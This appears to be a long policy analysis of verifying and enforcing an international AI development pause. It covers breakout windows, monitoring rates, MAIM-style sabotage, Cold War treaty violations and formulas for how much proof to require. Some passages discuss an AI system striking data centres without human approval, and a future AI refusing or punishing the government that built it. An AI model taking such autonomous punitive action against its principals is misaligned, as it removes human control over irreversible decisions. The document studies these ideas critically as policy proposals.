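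Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's simulations, if the follower matched the leader's safety work, the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportional cut to the assumed 10 per cent risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, which extends cooperation by more than six months. The agreement would still benefit if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by up to 27 per cent.

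A follower with the leader's computing capacity is much harder to deter. Even if it were still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, because its own research would be fast enough without diffusion. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a pause possible, but by Gan's formula the pause would last only about five months.

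China currently has far less computing capacity than the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. The national gap is similar. In the figures Forethought takes from Plan A, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's computing capacity before the deal and China has 8 per cent.

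Plan A would narrow the gap. By 2040 the American share would be 35 per cent and the Chinese share 20. In *AI 2040*, dozens of companies around the world also catch up with the frontier. If two countries had equally capable models, either could take the lead as soon as it started cheating, and the response window would depend on how large a lead was decisive. With equal computing capacity as well, cooperation could hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, but could never start if six months were enough. Plan A has safeguards that Gan leaves out, including the threat to destroy a violator's chips, and these would become more important as the gap narrowed.

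### How reliable the dates are

Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimated that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The same post suggested, only as an example, that progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts might take 18 months. Doubling that figure to 36 months moves the last date for cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

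The payoffs matter far more, but Gan acknowledges that the values given to survival and control are assumptions not based on evidence. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the same equations give a ξ of 0.69 and a critical window of 8.9 months, so cooperation fails around month 11. The chance of detection needed for deterrence rises from 32 to 50 per cent.

Replacing the assumed risks with those from Gan's simulations reveals another problem. If a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. Something else would have to sustain the agreement for the first six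 months. If the risk in a race is much lower, at 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries would gain so little from cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

Computing capacity may also grow more slowly than the fourfold a year that Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that in 2025 it grew about fourfold for OpenAI but only threefold for the world. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If total capacity grew at that rate, the time given by the simple catch-up formula would fall to 6.89 months in month 25 instead of month 17. In Gan's model, an agreement that froze the stock of chips would stop the decline.

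Gan also assumes that the violator's secret programme benefits from its country's growing computing capacity. That is reasonable if the violator diverts chips from declared data centres. But a covert project that depends on chips hidden before the agreement would not speed up as the country's capacity grew, provided inspectors could stop it from acquiring more chips. The shrinking window is therefore a greater concern for violations at declared sites, where detection is also likely to be quickest.

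Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that broke out at the start would pass the paused leader, but would then advance slowly because it had nobody left to copy. The leader would restart on schedule and still be first to AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6. Overtaking is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. It might be for cyber operations, which a violator can begin within days of having a usable model. But if all that matters is who reaches expert-level AI first, the main example exaggerates the follower's temptation to cheat.

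The model assumes that every finding is true and visible to both countries, and that more frequent findings cost only money. In practice, governments could also get findings sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but a false alarm could then make a country restart and end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Gan's results therefore show the value of faster detection, but not how much proof to require.

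### A standard that changes with time

The exact dates are too uncertain to write into a treaty, but in every variant where the countries have some time to respond at the start, they have less after two years. A fixed standard would therefore go out of date. Suppose an agreement requires its members to detect violations within a year, which is just enough at the start of Gan's pause. If the follower begins to cheat in month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the inspectors have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

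The 2015 Iran deal could use a single breakout time for a decade because it also capped centrifuges and uranium. An agreement that lets computing capacity grow needs deadlines that get shorter over time. Given Gan's catch-up times and a response lag of two months, the parties would have ten months to reach a finding if a violation began at the start of the pause, 6.6 months if it began one year in, and 3.7 months if it began two years in.

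Monitoring would have to increase on the same schedule. If the countries kept the initial rate of 0.0319 findings a month, the chance of catching a violator in time, assuming no response lag, would fall from 32 per cent to 24 per cent after one year and 17 per cent after two. It would be better for the agreement to specify a required chance of timely detection, and for the countries to recalculate at each review the inspections needed to achieve it.

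The timing of those reviews should depend on the number of chips as well as the calendar. The parties could count the declared stock, add an allowance for hidden chips, and use the total to set the date of the next review. If the stock had grown faster than expected, the next review would come sooner. This would also give each country a reason to limit its own expansion, since more chips would mean more intrusive inspections.

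The parties may become unable to meet the deadline on terms they will accept. The agreement should specify in advance what happens then, because a country close to a breakout would have a strong incentive to prolong negotiations. One option is to stop adding chips until monitoring improves. Another, which Gan suggests, is to schedule an earlier end to the pause, but the accumulated chips would then speed up development all at once. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that this faster progress can also reduce risk, because a developer spends less time with each dangerous model. In its scenario, a year-long pause that produces no safety knowledge lowers the total risk if it begins before month 12.8 of the 18-month period and raises it if it begins later. Stopping the growth in chips seems the safer default, since the parties can let it resume once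 inspectors can keep up.

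## What detection deters when no response can come in time

A hidden AI project could finish its training run months before other governments decided how to respond. Detection that late would still be useful if the expected consequences deterred governments from cheating. In "After Detection—What?", a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article written during a debate over how to detect secret nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that detection was not enough. He thought a government that expects to be caught will still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, avoid or put up with the reaction of others.

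### What a violator has to fear

In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé had already sorted the possible reactions into world opinion, the injured country's political response, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, summarises how little Iklé expected from most of them. International condemnation would soon fade. Sanctions would worry a cautious government more than a reckless one, and the injured country might drop them to protect a larger policy. Restorative measures would only cancel the violator's gain, so it could cheat on the terms "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures, such as a sustained military build-up, could leave the violator worse off than if it had complied,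 but the injured country would have to pay for them and accept the risks of an arms race.

Let G be the violator's gain if nobody responds and p the chance that others detect the violation. If they always respond in time but only restore the earlier position, the violator expects to gain (1 − p) × G. Even at a 90 per cent chance of detection, the violator still expects a tenth of the full gain, minus only the cost of the attempt.

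If the response comes too late to take the gain away, the violator keeps G but may suffer a punishment, L. Let c be the chance that the others carry out the punishment once they have detected the violation. Cheating then does not pay if

p × c × L ≥ G, or L ≥ G ÷ (p × c).

With an 80 per cent chance of detection and a 50 per cent chance of punishment once detected, the punishment has to be 2.5 times the violator's gain to deter a violation. If the chance of punishment is only 10 per cent, it has to be 12.5 times the gain. Better inspections cannot make up for that, since even certain detection would only reduce the figure to ten.

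Strategists call the first approach deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. Denial has to work within the response window. Punishment can come years later, as long as the violator is still vulnerable to it. (Gan's model combines the two, since a timely finding starts a race that leaves the violator worse off than complying.)

### Punishing a state that has already won

Nuclear deterrence relies on punishment that the victim can carry out even after losing the first exchange. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across the board. A state considering a nuclear first strike breaks even when

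V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where V is the value of winning, I the cost of the attack, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. Suppose that I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, winning must be worth about 12 to justify it. If the chance is 10 per cent, winning must be worth 910.

In the paper's model of the AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it in every domain. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides are ruined. Either way, a threat to punish the winner afterwards would not be credible.

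That conclusion depends on the advantage being total, and Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. AI may improve gradually enough that nobody gets far ahead, rivals may steal the leading model, and nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to keep a second-strike capability. A violator might also still need foreign trade, or foreign parts for its data centres.

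Punishment therefore remains credible while the other states can still hurt the violator and would rather do so than make terms with it. Sanctions could still hurt a state that had secretly trained a good hacking model, but they might not hurt a state with a working defence against nuclear missiles, and nor might anything else. Between these extremes, the other states could still punish the violator, but would have more to fear from doing so each month. The violator would expect this, which lowers c before the violation begins.

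### Three violations that went unremedied for years

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards. A large radar deep inside a country could help run a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. The Soviet Union built one anyway near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on the memoir of two Soviet experts to explain why. Building at a permitted site in the far north would have been extremely difficult, and the military could say that the inland radar was for tracking objects in space. The two experts wrote that nobody imagined the political trouble it would cause.

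The United States accused the Soviet Union of the violation in 1983. Soviet officials conceded in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty, but in public they kept to their story and made accusations about an American radar in Greenland. In August 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. At one point the Soviets offered to dismantle it if the United States would promise to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the radar without conditions, and the following month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament. Dismantling began in 1990 (Los Angeles Times,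 *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

The radar hurt the Soviet Union in several ways. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, it had become an argument for President Reagan's own missile-defence programme, although Reagan had announced that programme before making the accusation. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, joined the hardliners in rejecting the Soviet explanation. Above all, Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range missiles and could not get one while the radar stood.

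These consequences did not deter the Soviet military, which had not foreseen them, but they eventually led the Soviet Union to undo the violation, under a leader who wanted something from the United States. The seven years of argument did the United States little military harm, because the radar took years to build, was 30 storeys high and would have been easy to destroy in a war. Parties to an AI agreement could not count on any of these conditions, since a violator can copy a finished model in minutes and need not admit that it exists.

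The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much weaker the reaction can be when the violation is hidden. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Britain had no detailed inside account until a defector gave one in 1989. The British and American governments then raised the matter with Gorbachev mostly in private, while they wanted his cooperation on many other issues. Iklé had predicted that an injured party with larger policies to protect would react this way.

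President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and the three governments set up what Roberts calls a trilateral process to bring Russia into full compliance. The process lapsed within a few years, and the visitors never got into Russia's military laboratories. Late detection helped bring about an admission and some access to civilian sites. But the programme had run for almost two decades while the convention was in force, and Russia faced few consequences for it.

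In the INF case, the United States' main response was to leave the treaty, five years after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile. Withdrawal is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, because it returns both sides to where they would have been without an agreement. By then Russia had the missile in service, while the United States first tested one of its own weeks after leaving. Arms Control Wonk's Michael Krepon guesses that Russia's generals had wanted to recover what Gorbachev gave away in 1987. If so, the American response gave them what they wanted and let Russia share the blame for the treaty's end with the United States.

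Russia did face diplomatic consequences. In December 2018 the NATO allies jointly declared it in violation. But the United States still agreed in 2021 to extend New START, so the violation did not block the next agreement, whereas the one at Krasnoyarsk had threatened to. The prospect of being shut out of future treaties deters a government only if it wants those treaties and believes the other parties can do without them.

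### Threatening to sabotage the project

In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence by denial, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would sabotage the project before it finished. It would start with covert interference in the training run and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Because each side would expect this, neither should try to dominate the other.

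MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it depends on acting before a rival succeeds, whereas mutual assured destruction depends on retaliating after an attack. MAIM therefore works only if a state can act within the response window, and most of the criticism concerns whether a state could see enough, soon enough, to do so.

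AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how observers could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm, much as the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior US officials. A government with an alarming but unclear report could wait for more information or attack. If it thought its rival was also deciding whether to attack, it would have a further reason to attack first. More spying might make things worse, because information about a rival's progress can also help the spying country catch up.

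Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They want rivals to agree on inspections and an escalation ladder, so that a state has options short of an all-out attack. But according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the argument for inspections is circular. A state is supposed to gain access by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a red line, but it needs that access to tell whether the rival has crossed the line.

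Researchers also disagree about where the line should be. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a model trained to write ordinary software also becomes better at AI research, and that the line leaves little margin if recursion moves quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a line can deter without being exact, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that threshold lies.

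That last example also supports their critics. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy as a reason China might not dare to sabotage a US project, since it could not rule out that a cyberattack on a data centre would start a nuclear war. A threat of sabotage is not very credible if the target can deter it in this way.

Even a successful attack might only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers can return to an earlier snapshot of the model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.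 This is the same problem Iklé saw with restorative measures, since a state that risks nothing worse than losing its project may find it worth trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined violator would at least have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would make its intentions clear by refusing every demand for inspection. Both points seem right, but they make MAIM a way to slow a violator and gather evidence. The other side would probably have to threaten more than the project to deter a violator that expects to dominate the world. That would be deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes another route to the same outcome, in which better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective and leave only missile strikes.

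Stealing the violator's model weights could still work as sabotage after the training run. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts such theft as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would deny the violator its monopoly even if the violation were discovered late, but it would also give a second government a model that the agreement was meant to keep anyone from having.

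### Placing data centres within a rival's reach

Under Plan A, each country would build its data centres next to its rival to make denial quick and certain. This would reduce the response lag to hours. Chip factories and robots would also go in special zones that the other side could easily destroy, because a violator that kept them could soon rebuild. In Forethought's critique, Davidson points out that carrying out the threat would eventually mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries.

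In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps the peace by stopping either side from attacking. Under Plan A, a country has to attack to enforce the agreement, so the same fear would discourage enforcement. The attack could also leave the enforcing country further behind, because the plan lets each country keep some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to its capacity before the deal. If the United States cheated in 2040 and China responded as agreed, the stored chips would leave the United States with ten times China's capacity instead of less than twice. The United States could also have copied its new model elsewhere before the missiles arrived.

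China would bomb the data centres only if it thought that letting the project continue risked losing control of AI altogether. Davidson doubts that successive leaders would keep believing this, and notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips. He suggests that reliable AI systems could make the decision instead, bombing data centres without human approval if they detected a violation.

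An automatic response would be more credible, but it would make every false alarm a disaster. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each month would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one in ten years. A government might also trigger the system for reasons unrelated to AI. The comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* include a scenario in which China does so because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. A country that feared this would hesitate to put its data centres within the system's reach.

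### Punishment by the violator's own AI

Even if no government could punish a state for building superintelligence, the superintelligence itself might. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a widely endorsed public declaration that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by it. Future AI systems would learn of the declaration from their training data. A system that shared ordinary human ideas of fairness might refuse to reward the people who cheated to build it, or might punish them. Manheim thinks this would need far less unanimity than other proposals and no new mechanisms.

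The idea addresses the weakest point in deterrence by punishment, because the enforcer would grow stronger along with the violator. The enforcer would also have little trouble proving a violation, because it would have direct access to the records of its own training.

The declaration is hard to believe as a threat, though. A government that cheats will try to train a model that obeys it, and can remove the declaration from the training data or train the model to disregard it. Manheim accepts that an AI might not care about such norms, but argues that building one would be foolish, since even its makers could not trust an AI that was indifferent to promises. Many governments would instead trust an AI because it obeyed them. If a government put the chance of punishment by its own AI at 5 per cent, the threatened loss would have to be 20 times the hoped-for gain to deter it, even if detection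 were certain. A loss that large is hard to imagine when the hoped-for gain is control of the world. The declaration would take little effort and might make a few engineers or officials hesitate, but an agreement should not depend on it.

### When each threat needs its proof

Denial and punishment require proof at different times. A passage on nuclear strategy reproduced on the blog Isegoria describes the same difference between two kinds of missile force. Commanders whose missiles must be launched within 15 minutes or be destroyed face an awful choice whenever a warning is unclear, while commanders whose missiles can survive an attack have time to check.

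MAIM and Plan A's exposed data centres both rely on denial, the threat that another state will stop a violator's run before it finishes. If that state insists on near certainty before it acts, the violator can expect to finish first, and the threat loses most of its deterrent effect. So anyone who relies on denial must either be willing to act drastically on weak evidence or find milder ways to interrupt a run.

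Another six months of investigation would do little to weaken a threat of sanctions, provided the violator had not put itself beyond their reach. The parties can therefore demand strong proof before they punish, and they would probably need it to hold a coalition together. Iklé wrote that evidence must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many friendly governments in the 1980s when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Some of those governments concluded that they could not trust American evidence in later cases either. Roberts adds that governments sometimes dispute the evidence because that is easier than joining in the punishment.

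An agreement can make late punishment more credible. It could require data centres to keep tamper-proof records for years, so that investigators can still prove a violation after the run is over. It could also fix the penalties in advance, before the parties face a powerful violator they might want to placate. Two RAND proposals would help keep punishment possible for longer. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a crisis. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. A country that could survive a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to bomb a data centre on suspicion, and the rival would still risk punishment even after its project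 succeeded.

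## How much proof to require when waiting has a cost

A government that wants to stop a prohibited training run before it finishes may have to act before it is sure the run exists. How sure it should be depends on how much time is left, how much harm it would do by acting when there is no run, and how much harm would follow if it failed to stop a real one. Under some simplifying assumptions, a short formula gives the level of proof to require based on these factors.

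### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that inspectors report signs of a violation and that one further check would settle the matter. Let

- p be the probability that the violation is real,
- F the cost of a false alarm,
- M the cost of a missed violation,
- t the time the check takes, and
- W the breakout time left.

The government does not know when the violator will finish, so we treat every day of W as equally likely. The chance that the violator finishes during a check of length t is then t/W, or 1 if t is longer than W.

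Acting now is a mistake only if the other party was complying, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Waiting is a mistake only if the violation is real and the violator finishes first, which has an expected cost of p × (t/W) × M. The government should therefore act now when

p > F ÷ (F + (t/W) × M).

If F = 50, M = 100 and a check takes 30 days, a violator with 365 days left has an 8 per cent chance of finishing during the check, and the threshold is 0.86. The threshold falls to 0.60 with 90 days left and to 0.33 with 30. A faster check allows a higher standard of proof. If inspectors could complete it in ten days, the threshold with 90 days left would be 0.82.

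When the check takes all the time that is left, the formula reduces to F ÷ (F + M). The legal scholar John Kaplan proposed this rule for trials in 1967. Under this rule, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 91 per cent, as Jellema explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2025). The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* point out that a court usually cannot hold someone liable in proportion to the evidence. Governments, by contrast, can respond mildly to a weak suspicion.

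These numbers only illustrate the method. They depend on the assumptions that the check is conclusive, that the government knows W, and that its only options are to act or to wait for the check. Two further assumptions are that acting at once always stops a real violation and does no harm in that case, and that the violator does not change its plans when it notices the investigation.

The assumption that a justified response costs nothing is the easiest to correct. Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that Kaplan had counted only mistakes, although correct verdicts have costs and benefits too. Jellema reports that, with the same ten-to-one ratio, reasonable values for correct verdicts put the criminal standard between 55 and 95 per cent. Sanctions or an attack would be expensive even against a real violator. If the response costs R in that case, M − R replaces M in the formula, because a successful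 check would only postpone that cost. With R = 40, the threshold at 90 days rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

### When the response takes time to work

Now suppose that the response takes 20 days to take effect. An immediate response comes too late if the violator finishes within those 20 days, and a response after the check comes too late if the violator finishes within 50. Only the difference between these two chances is a reason to act early. If L is the response lag, the threshold becomes

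The formula is F ÷ (F + d × M), where d = (t + L)/W − L/W, with each fraction in d capped at 1.

| Breakout time left | Threshold with no lag | Threshold with a 20-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 90 days | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 days | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 40 days | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 30 days | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 25 days | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Under 20 days | 0.33 | No proof is enough |

The lag makes no difference while at least 50 days remain, because it adds the same risk to both choices. With less time, a response after the check is certain to be late, and an immediate response becomes less likely to work with each passing day, so the threshold rises again. Below 20 days, even certainty would not justify preventive action, though the evidence could still support a punishment later.

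In this example, a government needs more proof with 25 days left than with 50, even though it would probably feel the most pressure to act in the last few weeks.

When the breakout time is very uncertain, the government should average the risk of waiting over the possible times, not average the times themselves. For example, a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents might need six days or 19 months, depending on how many FLOP a dangerous model takes. If the two are equally likely, the average time is about 290 days, which would give a threshold of 0.83. Averaging the risk instead gives a threshold of 0.49 without a response lag, because the six-day project would certainly finish during the check. With a 20-day lag, the threshold is 0.95, because no response could stop the six-day project and there is little hurry to stop the 19-month one.

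### When the finishing date is known

Waiting is risky in these examples because the violator might finish on any day. If a spy obtained the project's schedule, showing that the run would end in exactly 90 days, the government could wait 40 days, begin a 30-day check and still have 20 days for the response. Waiting until day 40 adds no risk, so the government would gain nothing by acting on less than conclusive proof before then. After day 40, there is not enough time for both the check and the response, so the threshold drops immediately to 0.33. It stays there until day 70, when it becomes too late to respond.

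*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) describes a similar effect in statistics. If a correct finding is equally valuable at any time before a fixed deadline, the best test tends to conclude near the deadline. For normally distributed measurements, it never concludes earlier.

A government could seldom rely on such a date for an AI project, because the violator might add chips or start using a snapshot of the model before the run ended. But information about a project's schedule could be as valuable as further evidence that the project exists, since it might give inspectors time for a proper check.

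### How much a single alarm proves

The formula requires the probability of a violation, which can be far lower than a test's accuracy suggests. Suppose that one in 1,000 anomalies, such as unexplained rises in a data centre's power use, comes from a violation, and that a test catches 95 per cent of violations and flags 1 per cent of innocent anomalies.

Out of 100,000 anomalies, 100 are violations and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, so a flagged anomaly has about a 9 per cent chance of being a violation, well below every threshold in the table. Someone who heard that the test was wrong only 1 per cent of the time might conclude that the accused party was almost certainly guilty.

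A second test with the same error rates would raise the probability to 90 per cent if its errors were independent of the first test's, but they might not be. A faulty power supply could cause errors in two different sensors, and a legitimate but unusual type of computation could look suspicious on every test inspectors had. Evidence of a different kind, such as an interview with an engineer, may therefore add more than another sensor.

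A 9 per cent suspicion is still too high to ignore. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) deals with the same problem in medicine by giving doctors two thresholds. They should leave the patient alone below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without more tests above the upper one.

The same can be done here by giving the check a cost, C. Checking is better than doing nothing when

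p > C ÷ (M × (1 − t/W)).

If C is 1 and 90 days remain, the lower threshold is 1.5 per cent and the upper one is 59 per cent. The upper threshold is slightly below the earlier 60 per cent because that figure assumed checking had no downside. An ordinary anomaly has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a violation, which is too low to justify the check, but an anomaly that the test has flagged does justify it.

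Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation and then concentrate on the suspect site, for example by inspecting more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. They compare this with the IAEA's practice of recounting a nuclear site's material when its records look doubtful. Recounting is slow and costly, and the expense gives the inspected party a reason to keep good records.

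### When to stop gathering evidence

Evidence usually arrives a little at a time, and no single check settles the matter. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this case during the Second World War, after a US Navy officer complained that weapons trials went on firing rounds long after the result was obvious. Wald's sequential test updates one number after each observation:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if there is a violation ÷ probability of the same evidence if there is none.

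The inspectors choose the chances they will accept of accusing a compliant party (α) and of clearing a violator (β). They report a violation once the ratio reaches about (1 − β) ÷ α and clear the party once it falls to about β ÷ (1 − α). Between those limits, they keep gathering evidence. With α at 1 per cent and β at 5 per cent, the limits are 95 and about 0.05.

Suppose network traffic looks unusual on 40 per cent of days during a violation and on 10 per cent of days at a compliant site. Each unusual day multiplies the ratio by four, and each ordinary day multiplies it by two-thirds. Four unusual days in a row bring the ratio to 256 and end the test with an accusation, while eight ordinary days in a row clear the site. With a typical mix of days, the test would take about two weeks. If the daily readings are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer days on average.

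The limit of 95 does not depend on the base rate. If the starting probability is one in 1,000, a ratio of 95 raises it only to the 9 per cent calculated above. To reach a threshold of 0.60, the inspectors would have to continue until the ratio was about 1,500, which would take at least six unusual days in a row.

Wald's limits also stay the same however long the test lasts, which makes sense only if there is no deadline. Frazier and Yu proved in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that with a deadline the two limits should move towards each other until they meet. The observer then needs less and less evidence either to accuse a suspect or to clear one. In their model the two wrong answers do equal harm, and the limits close in on 50 per cent. With harms of 50 and 100 they would meet at 33 per cent, the figure the threshold formula gives when there is no time left for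 a check.

The proof requires that the penalty for missing the deadline be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer, and that the evidence not reveal when the deadline will come. The second condition might fail in an AI investigation. A reading that exposes a training run may also show how far the run has progressed, and inspectors should then use the revised deadline to decide how long they can keep investigating.

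### When nobody can put a number on the stakes

All these calculations depend on M, which is hard to estimate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers how heads of government might decide whether to sign a treaty against building superintelligence. It describes the consequence of wrongly refusing as human extinction, and the consequences of wrongly halting as lost economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and the risk of falling behind other countries. These descriptions are clear, but a government cannot calculate a ratio from them.

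Asking people how bad they think each kind of error is does not help much. Jellema describes a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. By Kaplan's formula, the patients would require 99 per cent certainty that a restraint was needed, and the doctors 12.5 per cent. Governments might differ in the same way, depending on whether they expected to be the accuser or the accused.

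Jellema proposes choosing costs, calculating the threshold, and revising the costs if the result looks unreasonable. A first attempt at a standard for detaining repeat violent offenders for up to two years gave a threshold of 10 per cent. Jellema judged this far too low and traced it to a cost ratio borrowed from a comparison between three days in hospital and a killing. Better-matched costs gave about 50 per cent. Negotiators could abuse this method by adjusting the costs to get the threshold they wanted, but they would at least have to show which costs they had changed.

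The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of M to F that a proposed threshold implies. Suppose a government insists on 95 per cent proof when 90 days remain and a check takes 30. It is implicitly treating a missed violation as only about a sixth as bad as a false alarm. A government that describes the violation as a threat to human survival would have trouble defending that threshold for a mild response, even if it could not put a number on M.

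A very large M creates the opposite problem. If M is a million and F is still 50, the threshold with a year left is 0.06 per cent. That is lower than the 0.1 per cent chance that an ordinary anomaly is a violation, so by this threshold the government should act against every anomaly without testing it, and it would be wrong 999 times in 1,000. Any government could also justify an attack it already wanted by describing a terrible enough outcome.

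Part of the mistake is to increase M while leaving F unchanged. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns that eliminating a worst case can impose high costs or create new risks of unknown size. Suppose that attacking an innocent nuclear power had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war as bad as the violation. F would then be at least 1 per cent of M, and the threshold with a year left would be about 11 per cent, however large M was. This helps less when time is short, because with 30 days left and no response lag the threshold would still fall to 1 per cent.

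An agreement may therefore need to limit the responses that a low probability of violation can justify. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that anyone who wants to guard against catastrophes but still allow some trade-offs seems to need a rule of this kind, such as a threshold below which a catastrophic risk does not count. An AI agreement could say that no suspicion below 50 per cent justifies an irreversible response, whatever the stakes. Any such figure is arbitrary, and the limit will sometimes protect a real violator. Without a limit, though, complying would not make a party safe from attack, which would remove much of the reason to join.

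Even a low probability of a violation could trigger measures that preserve the chance to act later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm when regulators do not know how large or likely it is. Pausing the suspected run is the clearest example. If the run stops during the check, the violator cannot finish first, so t/W falls to zero and the government can wait for proof before doing anything drastic. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, such a pause could cover a whole class of training runs. Baker and colleagues would reserve pauses for extreme cases because idle data centres are expensive. A pause also works only on computers that inspectors can see, since a hidden project would ignore it.

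### When governments disagree about the probability

Even if governments agreed on the costs, they might not agree on p. Suppose one government thinks that one anomaly in 100 is a violation and another thinks it is one in 1,000. If both calculate correctly after the same flag from the same test, the first puts the probability of a violation at 49 per cent and the second at 9 per cent.

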